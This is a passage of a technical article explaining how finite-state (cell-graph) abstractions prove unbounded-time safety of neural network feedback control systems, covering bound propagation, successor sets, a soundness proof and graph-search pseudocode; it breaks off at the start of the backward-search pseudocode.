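# Finite-state abstractions of neural feedback loops: proving safety for unlimited time by graph analysis

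## Neural feedback loops, safety without a time limit, and finite graphs

A neural feedback loop consists of a physical system and a neural network that controls it. At each step, for as long as the system runs, the network takes in the system's current state and sets a control input. Such loops fly drones, drive cars and move legged robots. Finite-state abstraction is a method for proving, before the system runs, that the loop never enters a dangerous state. It divides the infinite space of states into finitely many regions, records which regions the system might move between in one step, and searches the resulting graph for a path from a starting region to a dangerous one. If no such path exists, the system is safe for all time.

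"Neural network control system" and "neural feedback system" mean the same thing, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out. Most work on verifying these loops uses reachability analysis, which computes the set of states a system can reach. Finite-state abstraction also uses reachability analysis, but only for one control period at a time, and then analyzes a graph to prove safety for unlimited time.

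### The loop in equations

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of n real numbers, for instance the position and speed of a car, and two equations describe one turn of the loop:

u = N(x)

x′ = f(x, u, d), with d ∈ D

Here N is the neural network, u is the control input, f is the plant's law of motion, and x′ is the state one control period later. The disturbance d covers what the model leaves out, such as wind or an imprecise actuator. Its value is unknown but lies in a bounded set D, so a proof must hold for every value in D. If a differential equation describes the plant, f gives its solution after one control period with u held fixed. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses nearly this form, but adds a bounded error to the controller's measurements.

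Many of the controllers in this literature are ReLU networks (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit"). Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and replaces every negative entry of the result by zero:

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on.

The output layer is a weighted sum without the max. Each hidden neuron is either off or passes its input through unchanged, so for any one pattern of on and off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The difficulty is that a network with M hidden neurons has up to 2^M patterns, although Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) observed in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* that many cannot occur within a given region of the state space.

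A small example of a neural feedback loop is a car that a neural network steers toward the centre of its lane. Let x be the car's position in metres relative to the centre, negative on the left and positive on the right. In each control period the controller shifts the car by u and the wind shifts it by d, so the next position is x′ = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.2. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output weights −0.5 and 0.5, so it computes u = −0.5x. The loop is then x′ = 0.5x + d, which means that each period halves the car's offset from the centre and adds the shift from the wind.

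### Safety with and without a time limit

Safety is defined using an initial set X₀, which holds the states from which the system may start, and an unsafe set B, which holds the states it must never enter. For the car, let X₀ be the interval from −1 to 1 and let B be all states more than 2 metres from the centre. A trajectory is an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … that begins in X₀ and follows the loop equations at every step, for some choice of disturbances. The loop is safe for unbounded time if no trajectory contains a state in B.

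The obvious way to check this is to apply the equations to the whole initial set. For any set of states S, let F(S) be the set of all possible next states, over every x in S and every d in D. Let R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = F(Rₜ). If none of R₀, R₁, …, R_T meets B, then no trajectory is unsafe within T steps. These sets usually can't be computed exactly, so verification tools compute over-approximations, which are guaranteed to contain every reachable state and may contain others. Much current work covers only a finite horizon of this kind. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) include T in the definition of the system itself, requiring every trajectory to reach a goal within T steps and avoid the unsafe states up to then. Even with this time limit, they call scalability the central obstacle.

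A proof over a fixed horizon suits a manoeuvre that ends, but not cruise control, because a proof for T steps does not cover step T + 1. Suppose training had gone slightly wrong and the lane-keeping network computed u = 0.01x, pushing the car outwards by one per cent of its error each period. Even without wind, a car that starts 1 metre off centre is 1.99 metres off after 69 steps, so every check up to that point succeeds, but at step 70 it passes the 2-metre limit. A longer horizon still leaves later steps unchecked. In the cruise-control problem that Bacci and colleagues studied, a training episode lasted at most 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second, so a proof of that length would cover only 100 seconds of driving.

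Over-approximation error also grows with the horizon, because each step starts from a set that already includes the excess from the one before. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a controller that acts more often usually controls better but needs more steps to cover the same stretch of time. More error therefore builds up, and the region that existing methods can prove safe shrinks.

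In one case, a finite computation does settle whether the system is safe for unlimited time. If the set for some step k lies wholly inside the sets already computed, further steps cannot produce new states. Bacci and colleagues use this as their stopping test.

### Inductive invariants

What such a computation has found is an inductive invariant: a set I of states with three properties.

- It contains every initial state: X₀ ⊆ I.
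- It contains no unsafe state: I ∩ B = ∅.
- The loop never leaves it: F(I) ⊆ I.

Safety follows by induction. The state x₀ is in I because I contains the initial set. If xₜ is in I, then so is xₜ₊₁, whatever the disturbance, because F(I) ⊆ I. Hence every state of every trajectory is in I, and none of them is unsafe. This proves safety for unlimited time, though we only need to check one step of the dynamics, from every state in I. For the car with u = −0.5x, the interval from −1 to 1 works because one step maps it into the interval from −0.7 to 0.7.

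In control theory, a set of states is *forward-invariant* if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) consider a regulator who receives a finished controller from a vendor and must decide whether to certify it. A forward-invariant set that avoids the unsafe states would justify approving the controller for every initial state in the set.

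If a loop is safe, an inductive invariant exists, because the set of all states the loop can reach is one. Finding an invariant simple enough to write down and check is hard. Checking a candidate box is comparatively easy, since one can use a neural network verification tool to try to prove that one step maps the box into itself. But the loops are highly nonlinear, and Song and colleagues consider it unlikely that an invariant of such a loop will be a box. They therefore train a second, invertible network to warp the state space so that a box becomes invariant. This method produced proven invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems.

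The choice of variables matters as much as the shape. In the cruise-control problem, one car follows another along a straight road, and a crash means that the gap between them is zero. Bacci and colleagues first enclosed the reachable states in boxes, which were so loose that they included a crash. Octagons kept track of the gap and excluded the crash, but no invariant appeared, because both cars keep moving and every step brings positions that no earlier set contained. They found an invariant only with a hand-designed shape that recorded the gap and ignored the absolute position. Any method that lays a grid over a bounded region has the same problem, since a variable that grows without bound will eventually take the system off the grid.

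### From sets of states to sets of cells

An arbitrary set of real vectors has no finite description, so searching through all candidate invariants is impossible. Finite-state abstraction divides a bounded region of the state space into finitely many cells, usually boxes, and considers only unions of whole cells as candidates. K cells give 2^K such unions, but a graph search finds a suitable one, if one exists, without trying them all.

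Each cell is a node of the graph. An edge, or transition, runs from one cell to another whenever the over-approximated next states of the first overlap the second. One extra node represents everything beyond the grid, as in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), and it counts as unsafe unless shown otherwise. The graph must include every step the real system can take, a requirement that Sun and colleagues state as a *simulation relation*. Every real state belongs to some node, and whenever the real system can step from x to x′, an edge leads from the node of x to a node of x′. Every real trajectory therefore has a matching path in the graph.

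Suppose a set of cells covers the initial set, includes no cell that touches the unsafe set, and has no edge leaving it. Then the union I of those cells is an inductive invariant. It contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and since the edges account for every possible step, the absence of an outgoing edge means that F(I) ⊆ I. We can therefore prove safety for infinitely many states and unlimited time by checking that no cell reachable from the initial cells in a finite graph touches the unsafe set.

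For the car, we divide the stretch from −3 to 3 into six cells, each 1 metre wide. The cell from 0 to 1 has next states between −0.2 and 0.7, so it has edges to itself and to the cell from −1 to 0. By symmetry, the cell from −1 to 0 has edges to itself and to the cell from 0 to 1. These two cells cover the initial set, have no edges to other cells, and don't overlap the unsafe set, which proves that the car is safe for unlimited time.

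### Why only one of the two answers is a proof

If the search finds no path from an initial cell to an unsafe one, the loop is safe, within the limits of the plant model and the assumed disturbances. If it finds a path, the result is inconclusive. The path may correspond to a real trajectory, or it may exist only because the cells are coarse and the over-approximations include too much. For example, dividing the same stretch of road into two cells, from −3 to 0 and from 0 to 3, puts both initial and unsafe states in each cell. The proof then fails immediately, although the car is as safe as before. Proving a loop unsafe requires a concrete trajectory that enters B, and the graph can at best suggest where to look for one.

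Some gap of this sort is unavoidable. *Reachability*, the question of whether a system can ever get to a given state, is undecidable even for physical systems under ordinary programmed controllers, as *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) notes. Such systems can imitate a general-purpose computer, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every loop. A method that always finishes and never wrongly declares a loop safe must therefore sometimes give no answer.

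An experiment by Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, shows how wide the gap can be. They used the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With about 340,000 cells, they proved that the car always reaches the top for disturbances of up to 0.25 on the control input, which itself took the values −1, 0 and 1. In simulations with the worst disturbance at every step, the car still reached the top for every disturbance strength below 0.5. The simulations are not a proof, because they covered only 10,000 starting points for each setting, but Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the difference to over-approximation, which smaller cells could reduce.

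Failure to prove safety is not evidence of danger. Bacci and colleagues use polyhedra instead of a fixed grid, but their method can also prove controllers safe but not unsafe. It proved 20 of 22 cruise controllers safe. When they allowed a small error in the measurements, the number fell to 5, and they wrote that only a few of the controllers had "retained safety". Under their own procedure, though, the other controllers may be unsafe, the abstraction may have been too coarse, or the 300-second limit may have been too short.

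### Origins

Finite-state descriptions of continuous motion are older than neural controllers. Mathematicians had long used them under the name symbolic dynamics, and according to Reißig (2009), in *Computing abstractions of nonlinear systems*, systematic work on nonlinear systems began around 1980. C. S. Hsu introduced cell-to-cell mapping that year. The abstract of *A Theory of Cell-to-Cell Mapping Dynamical Systems* gives a practical reason for it. Measurement and computation have limited accuracy, so in practice we can treat a state variable only as a collection of very small intervals, not as a continuum of points.

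Hsu wanted a global picture of a system's behaviour, not a proof of safety. *Cell mapping description for digital control system with quantization effect* (2007) describes the simplest version of the technique, in which each cell has exactly one successor, the cell its centre point moves into. This method finds periodic motions, and the regions from which the system settles into them, with little computation. But a state near the edge of a cell may move to a different cell, and the map would miss that transition.

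Guarantees came from computer science and control theory. Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with discrete switching. *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (2000) surveyed classes of these systems that have a purely discrete counterpart with exactly the same temporal-logic properties (statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens). This exact match requires severe restrictions on either the continuous or the discrete part of the system. Reißig's weaker definition requires an abstraction to include all the behaviour of the original system but allows it to include spurious behaviour as well. The cell graph is an abstraction in this weaker sense.

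Researchers began applying the idea to neural controllers in about 2018. Sun and colleagues considered a robot with linear dynamics, steered by a ReLU network using laser scans of the surroundings. They started with an edge between every pair of abstract states, deleted the edges that a solver proved impossible, and worked backwards from the obstacles until they found no more states that could lead to a collision. Their definition of safety already covered all future time, so the later claim by Bacci and colleagues to have the first method for time-unbounded safety of neural controllers seems inconsistent with this work. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) also continued the search until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

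*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, classes discrete abstraction among the early approaches and reports that it has since attracted less attention than methods that scale better. One reason the survey gives is that in most cases it is unrealistic to assume that a discrete abstraction can model the environment faithfully. The other is that the abstractions are prone to combinatorial explosion. Work on discrete abstraction has continued, however. In 2024, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues built a cell graph for a controller that acts continuously, with no control period.

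## Building the graph: cells, controller bounds and successor cells

To build the graph, we divide a bounded region of the state space into cells and add the outside node. We then process each cell c as follows:

1. Find a set U_c that contains every control input the network can give when the state is in c.
2. Find a set P_c that contains every state the plant can be in one control period later, for any starting state in c, any control input in U_c and any disturbance in D.
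3. Draw an edge from c to every cell that P_c overlaps, and to the outside node if any part of P_c lies beyond the grid.

The calculations for each cell are independent, so a computer can run many at once. In the mountain-car problem, Julian and Kochenderfer needed 73 seconds on one processor to bound the network on every cell, and a couple of seconds to compute the reachable sets.

### Cells and the outside node

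We form the cells by cutting the range of each state variable into intervals, so each cell is a box with one interval per variable. With κ intervals for each of n variables, there are κⁿ cells (*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, 2026).

The intervals can differ in width. One of the systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* is VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its grid has 380 intervals for the intruder's relative altitude, from −3,000 to 3,000 feet, and they are narrowest around zero, where the aircraft are closest to colliding. It also has 43 intervals for the aircraft's own climb rate and 40 for the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, which makes 653,600 cells in total.

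Neighbouring closed boxes share a face, so a state on that face belongs to both. To put every state in exactly one cell, we can use half-open intervals, which include only their lower end, and close the last interval in each dimension. The soundness proof only requires every state to be in at least one cell, so closed boxes also work, but they add some edges to the graph.

Since we don't compute how the system moves beyond the grid, the outside node gets an edge to itself and to every cell. If we count the outside node as unsafe, these edges make no difference, because the proof has already failed once a path reaches it. But sometimes the outside is safe. For VerticalCAS, it includes intruders more than 3,000 feet above or below, which are no danger yet but may come closer. The analysis therefore adds the highest and lowest altitude cells to the reachable set again at every step. In the graph,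 this means that the outside node is safe and has edges to those cells instead of to every cell. Such a shortened list must include every cell that the system can enter from outside within one period.

Finally, we mark a node as initial if its cell overlaps the initial set X₀, and as unsafe if its cell overlaps the unsafe set B. The whole cell counts as unsafe even if only one corner of it lies in B.

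### Bounding a continuous control input

The simplest way to bound a network on a cell is interval propagation, which computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and h, then Wx + b lies between

W⁺l + W⁻h + b and W⁺h + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ is W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero. The ReLU function never decreases, so we get the range of its output by applying it to both ends. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, bound a robot's controller this way on each cell of its state space, and their method accepts any continuous, strictly increasing activation function.

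Interval propagation is fast but ignores that all neurons depend on the same state. For example, the network max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) outputs 1 everywhere on the cell from 0 to 2. Its first neuron ranges from 1 to 3 and its second from 0 to 2, so interval propagation bounds the output between −1 and 3.

Linear bound propagation avoids this error by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of numbers. Suppose a neuron's input y lies between p and q. If p ≥ 0, then max(0, y) is simply y, and if q ≤ 0, it is zero. If the sign can change, then

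αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ q(y − p)/(q − p)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this range.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines these lines. For an upper bound on the output, we start from the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of neurons. We replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. We then write the inputs of those neurons as weighted sums of the previous layer, and repeat until only the state x remains. The result is a linear function of x that is at least as large as the network's output everywhere in the cell. To maximize it over a box, we take the upper end of each state variable's range if its coefficient is positive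 and the lower end if it is negative. We find the range [p, q] of each neuron by running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads to it. For the two-neuron network above, both neurons are active throughout the cell, so the linear bounds are exact and give the correct output, 1.

The remaining error comes from neurons whose input changes sign within the cell. For max(0, x) on the cell from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75x + 0.75, which is 0.75 too high at x = 0. If we split the cell at zero, the bounds are exact on both halves. Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It bounds the output on a box, splits the box if the bound is too loose, and tries again on the pieces. It can also split on a neuron, treating the cases "on" and "off" separately. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which side of a box to cut. One cuts the longest side, and the other cuts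 the side with the largest product of length and coefficient in the linear bound, since that variable contributes most to the spread. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

Splitting a cell in this way does not add nodes to the graph. We either merge the bounds for the pieces into a single set U_c for the whole cell, or compute next states for each piece and give the cell all the resulting edges.

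### Controllers that read images

We cannot directly compute bounds of this kind for a runway-taxiing controller that takes camera images, because a cell is a set of aircraft positions and headings, while the network's inputs are pixels. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate the runway image for a given position and heading. This generator has two more inputs, called latent variables, for changes in the image that the state does not determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

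For each cell, Katz and colleagues then used a verifier as an optimiser to find the smallest and largest control input over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The latent variables need no grid because, like a disturbance, they may take any allowed value at every step. The resulting set U_c accounts for every image that the generator can produce for the cell, but not for other images.

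### Controllers that choose from a list of actions

Some networks compute a score for each of a few actions, and the system takes the action with the highest score. Here U_c is a list, and we test the actions one by one. For action k, we ask a verifier whether any state x in the cell satisfies

N_k(x) ≥ N_j(x) for every other action j.

We leave action k off the list only if the verifier proves that no such state exists. If it finds one or runs out of time, we put k on the list. We use ≥ rather than > so that ties count for both actions.

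VerticalCAS has nine advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory, so every cell needs 81 queries. The verifier ReluVal completed the total of over 52 million queries in 5.54 hours of processor time, less than half a millisecond each. The queries are easy because the networks are small, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and because fewer neurons change sign within a small cell.

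Evaluating the network at random points in the cell can miss an action that it outputs only in a small corner. This happened in one of the mountain-car cells.

### What current verifiers offer

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics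 processor.

The results also give a rough idea of how much branch and bound helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that used linear bounds without branch and bound, proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the gap may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

The competition networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, so verifiers can easily handle a controller with five layers of 25 neurons. For such controllers, the number of queries is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of each one, unless the queries have an unusual form. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, for example, needed to show that the taxiing network's output stays within a fixed distance of a linear function of the state. In 2024, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum, could neither prove nor disprove this for about 80 per cent of the cells, even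 when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours. The team suspected that this was because the property involves inputs and outputs together, which the tools did not directly accept. These queries have since become a VNN-COMP benchmark, and a new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, allows more general properties.

For a cell graph, a verifier's mistakes matter more than its speed. If it wrongly reports that no state in a cell selects an action, the graph loses edges that the real system may follow. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Some of these may be missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. False proofs can also go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample, because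 the organisers don't generally know the right answers in advance. A long-term aim of the competition is to require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program could check.

### The plant's next states

Once we have U_c, we need a set that contains f(x, u, d) for every x in c, u in U_c and d in D. The most direct way is to bound each term of the equation and add up the bounds. For the mountain car, with position p and velocity v, the equations are

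p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.0015(u + d) − 0.0025 cos(3p), with |d| ≤ w.

The next position lies between the sum of the smallest values of p and v and the sum of the largest. For the next velocity, Julian and Kochenderfer take the smallest and largest values of cos(3p) over the cell and let the disturbance push by w in either direction. This gives a box, but the box contains combinations of p′ and v′ that cannot occur together. Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels v:

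v′ − p′ = −p + 0.0015(u + d) − 0.0025 cos(3p).

Bounding the right-hand side gives two more inequalities, which cut corners off the box. The result is a polygon with at most six sides.

The choice of coordinates also affects how tight such bounds are. HorizontalCAS, a companion to VerticalCAS that issues turn advisories, originally represented the intruder's position by distance and bearing. Bounds on the next distance and bearing were so loose that the networks used for verification used Cartesian coordinates instead.

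Another method needs only a simulation and a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that two states a distance r apart are at most Lr apart after one step. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* fixes a control input, simulates the plant from the centre of the cell, and draws a ball around the result with radius L times half the cell's longest side. This works for complicated equations, but a long, thin cell gets the same large radius in every direction. Growth bounds, a common refinement, limit the spread in each direction separately.

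These methods bound the controller first and then let the plant use any control input in U_c from any state in c. Vlantis and colleagues write this as a function F that takes a box of states and a box of control inputs and returns a box of next states. Because the two steps are separate, any verifier can bound the network, and its bounds remain valid when the assumptions about the plant change. Julian and Kochenderfer could therefore try several disturbance strengths without bounding the network again. The drawback is that the calculation pairs states with control inputs that the network would never give there.

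The alternative is to bound the plant and the network together. Li and colleagues treat the whole closed loop as one function of the state and compute linear bounds on it. α,β-CROWN has linear bounds for sines, cosines, products and quotients as well as for network layers, so it can include many plants directly. Akinwande and colleagues bound a plant function of several variables as a unit, instead of breaking it into elementary operations. Their branch and bound can then split a neuron or the domain of a plant function.

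### Disturbances, model error and people

The set P_c must also cover errors in the plant equation's predictions. If we know that the real next state differs from the predicted one by at most 0.1 in some variable, we widen P_c by 0.1 on both sides in that variable.

When a person carries out the controller's decisions, each action stands for a range of responses. For example, VerticalCAS may advise the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The analysis then assumes that the pilot accelerates at 12.2 feet per second squared, plus or minus a margin δ, until reaching that rate. The proof covers every pilot whose acceleration lies in this range, but not one who responds more slowly. The range has to be fairly narrow because formal analysis counts every possible response equally, however improbable, whereas the system's designers had weighted responses by their probability.

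### Motion between two decisions

A graph with one edge per control period describes the plant's state only at the moments of decision, but the plant keeps moving between them. The car in the lane-keeping example might be 1.9 metres off centre at one decision, drift to 2.1 metres, and be back at 1.8 metres by the next. It would then have crossed the 2-metre limit even though it was within the limit at both decisions.

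If the plant equation is a differential equation, reachability tools can compute a set that contains the whole motion during the period as well as its end. If this set overlaps the unsafe set, we mark the cell itself as unsafe. The edges still depend only on where the motion ends.

A controller that acts continuously poses another difficulty, because the control input changes with the state during each time step. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network near each cell with a linear function plus an error term, so that an ordinary reachability tool could handle the loop. This replacement is valid only in a limited region around the cell, which the system might leave during the step. They first guessed the region from simulated trajectories and added a margin. Then they computed the motion, and if it left the region, they enlarged the region and repeated the computation. They derived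 the error term from sampled differences between the network and the linear function. Since the verifiers left about 80 per cent of these error bounds undecided, the graphs are good evidence of safety but not a complete proof.

### Drawing and storing the edges

Julian and Kochenderfer's pseudocode finds the successors of c by testing P_c against every cell, which takes K² tests over all K cells. On a uniform grid, we can compute the successors directly. If P_c is a box, we divide its lower and upper ends in each variable by the cell width to get the first and last interval it overlaps. The successors of c are all the cells in the block that these intervals span. If P_c is a polygon, we can find the block for its bounding box and drop the cells that the polygon misses.

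If the network could output any of several actions, we compute P_c for each action separately and draw edges for all of them. A single box around all the next states would also be sound, but it could include states that none of the actions lead to. For example, if an aircraft turns either hard left or hard right, a box around both outcomes would also include the path straight ahead, which the aircraft does not take.

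A graph with K cells can have up to K² edges. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, study the related problem of designing a controller from a cell graph, and find that the list of transitions quickly exceeds a computer's working memory. They trained a neural network to reproduce the successor sets, measured its largest error over all the cells and inputs, and enlarged its outputs by that amount so that no transition was missing. This cut the memory needed to design the controller by a factor of about 130,000 on average. Simpler ways to save memory are to store only the first and last cell of each block, or to recompute successors as needed during the search.

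### A one-dimensional example

The whole construction is short enough to do by hand for the plant x′ = 1.5x + u with the controller

u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x)

and the safe set from −4 to 4. Left alone, the plant multiplies its state by 1.5 in every period. The network computes u = −x, so the real loop is x′ = 0.5x, but we will bound the controller and the plant separately.

On a cell [a, b] that does not have zero in its interior, interval propagation gives a control input between −b and −a. The term 1.5x lies between 1.5a and 1.5b. The next states therefore lie in

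[1.5a − b, 1.5b − a].

We use a grid that covers exactly the safe set, so the outside node represents the unsafe set. We first divide the grid into two cells of width 4, [−4, 0) and [0, 4]. From [0, 4], the next states lie in [−4, 6], and from [−4, 0), they lie in (−6, 4). Both ranges overlap both cells and extend beyond the grid, so each cell has edges to itself, the other cell and the outside node.

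Now let the cells be 2 wide. The calculation for all four of them is:

| Cell | Control inputs | Next states | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = [−4, −2) | (2, 4] | (−4, 1) | A, B, C |
| B = [−2, 0) | (0, 2] | (−3, 2) | A, B, C |
| C = [0, 2) | (−2, 0] | (−2, 3) | B, C, D |
| D = [2, 4] | [−4, −2] | [−1, 4] | B, C, D |

The graph has twelve edges between cells and none from a cell to the outside node, which is enough to prove the loop safe. Several edges are spurious. For instance, the real loop takes D into the interval from 1 to 2, so it never moves from D to B.

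With closed cells, the graph would have fourteen edges instead of twelve, because the next states of C would touch A at −2 and those of B would touch D at 2. With half-open cells, the next states of C do not include their lower end, −2, because reaching it would require x = 0 in the plant and x = 2 in the controller, and C does not contain 2.

### Sensor error

A controller often receives a measurement of the state instead of the state itself. If each measurement can be off by up to e, a true state in the cell [a, b] can produce any reading from a − e to b + e. We therefore bound the network's output over the enlarged cell [a − e, b + e]. We keep the original cell for the plant, because the error affects only the controller's input.

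In the example, let e = 0.1. For D, the network's input ranges from 1.9 to 4.1, so the control input lies between −4.1 and −1.9. The next states run from 3 − 4.1 = −1.1 to 6 − 1.9 = 4.1, so D now has an edge to the outside node. Even a far smaller error would add this edge, because the next states of D reach the boundary of the grid without any error.

Enlarged cells also take longer to analyse. For HorizontalCAS, enlarging the cells by 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder made ReluVal take about a hundred times as long. Many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, and the proof no longer succeeded.

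### Controllers with memory

So far, the control input has depended only on the current state or a measurement of it. If it also depends on something the controller remembers, the node must include that memory. VerticalCAS uses the previous advisory to choose one of its nine networks, so a node is a pair (c, a) of a cell and an advisory. An edge leads from (c, a) to (c′, a′) if the network for a can issue a′ somewhere in c, and the aircraft can then move from c to c′. If we left out a, we would have to allow every advisory that any of the nine networks could issue.

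Delays have the same effect. If a pilot may take up to three seconds to respond, the aircraft may still be following any of the last three advisories. The analysis must then record which sequence of three advisories led to each cell, and nine advisories allow up to 9³ = 729 such sequences. A memory that holds real numbers, as in a recurrent network, instead adds dimensions to the grid.

### Rounding

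Computers store most real numbers only approximately, which can cause two errors in the graph. First, an edge can go missing if the true upper end of P_c lies just above a cell boundary and the computed one lies just below it. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every operation, so that the computed set always contains the exact one. In the example, the upper end for D is 1.5 · 4 − 2 = 4, which a computer can represent exactly, so outward rounding does not change it. Widening every set by a fixed safety margin instead would add an edge to the outside node.

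The second error is in the controller. The onboard network also computes with rounded numbers, so its output differs slightly from the N(x) in the equations and may depend on the order in which the chip adds the terms. We have to estimate the largest possible difference and widen U_c by that amount. If the controller chooses from a list of actions, we instead keep every action whose score is within that margin of the highest.

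Many verifiers don't take these steps. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, which may not match how the network actually runs. Among the 2026 entries, PyRAT's developers state that its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and its competition entry includes no such statement.

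### Why the graph is sound

The graph is sound if every real trajectory has a matching path. This follows from four conditions:

- Every state lies in at least one node, counting the outside node.
- For each cell c, the set U_c contains every control input that the network can give when the true state is in c.
- The set P_c contains f(x, u, d) for every x in c, u in U_c and d in D.
- Each cell c has an edge to every node that P_c overlaps, and the outside node has an edge to every node.

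Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be a trajectory. We show by induction that there is a path c₀, c₁, c₂, … in the graph with xₜ in cₜ at every step t.

For the first step, x₀ lies in some node c₀ by the first condition. Since x₀ is an initial state, c₀ overlaps the initial set, so it is an initial node.

Now suppose the path matches the trajectory up to step t. By the first condition, the next state xₜ₊₁ lies in some node, which we call cₜ₊₁. We need an edge from cₜ to cₜ₊₁. If cₜ is the outside node, the edge exists by the fourth condition. Otherwise cₜ is a cell. The control input uₜ is in U_c for this cell by the second condition, so xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ) is in P_c by the third. Since xₜ₊₁ is in both cₜ₊₁ and P_c, the two sets overlap, and the edge exists by the fourth condition, which completes the proof.

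Any trajectory that entered the unsafe set would therefore have a matching path to an unsafe node, so if the graph has no such path, the system is safe for unlimited time. The same argument works for controllers with memory if the state is paired with a memory value.

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) states the result for paths of a fixed length. Together, the graph's paths of that length cover everything the system can do in that many steps. The paper also notes that a cell usually has several successors even if the system is deterministic. Without disturbances, each state has exactly one next state, but different states in the same cell may move to different cells.

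Extra edges can't invalidate the proof, because it doesn't require every edge to match a real transition, but a missing edge can if the system makes that transition from even one state. The most damaging omission is to leave out the outside node and draw edges only between cells. Suppose the controller in the example fails and always outputs zero, so that x′ = 1.5x. The next states of D = [2, 4] are then [3, 6], and a system that starts at 3 leaves the safe set in one step. Without the outside node, the only edge from D leads back to D. The graph has no unsafe node, so the search would return "safe" for any plant and any controller.

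## Deciding safety on the graph

We decide safety on the finished graph by checking whether any path leads from an initial node to an unsafe one. We can start at the initial nodes and follow the edges forwards, or start at the unsafe nodes and follow them backwards. Either search takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

### Searching forwards

The forward search collects every node that a path from an initial node can reach:

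```
reached ← all initial nodes
queue ← all initial nodes
while queue is not empty:
    remove a node c from queue
    if c is unsafe:
        return "inconclusive"
    for each edge from c to a node c′:
        if c′ is not in reached:
            add c′ to reached and to queue
return "safe"
```

No node enters the queue twice, so the search examines each edge at most once. The search always ends because the graph is finite and nodes are never removed from the reached set. If it returns "safe", the reached set is a fixed point, meaning that one more step would add no nodes. The reached set is also a closed safe set of cells, so the union of those cells is an inductive invariant.

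To explain an "inconclusive" answer, we can record each new node's predecessor in the search and trace the predecessors back from the unsafe node. The resulting path is an abstract counterexample. If nodes leave the queue in the order they entered it, this path is a shortest abstract counterexample.

The forward search needs successors only for the cells it reaches, so we can wait to bound the network and the plant on a cell until that cell leaves the queue. The pseudocode in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* does this by running the verifier inside the search loop, although for the experiments Julian and Kochenderfer ran it on every cell beforehand.

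### Searching backwards

The backward search marks the unsafe nodes, then every node with an edge to a marked node, and so on:

```
marked ← all unsafe nodes
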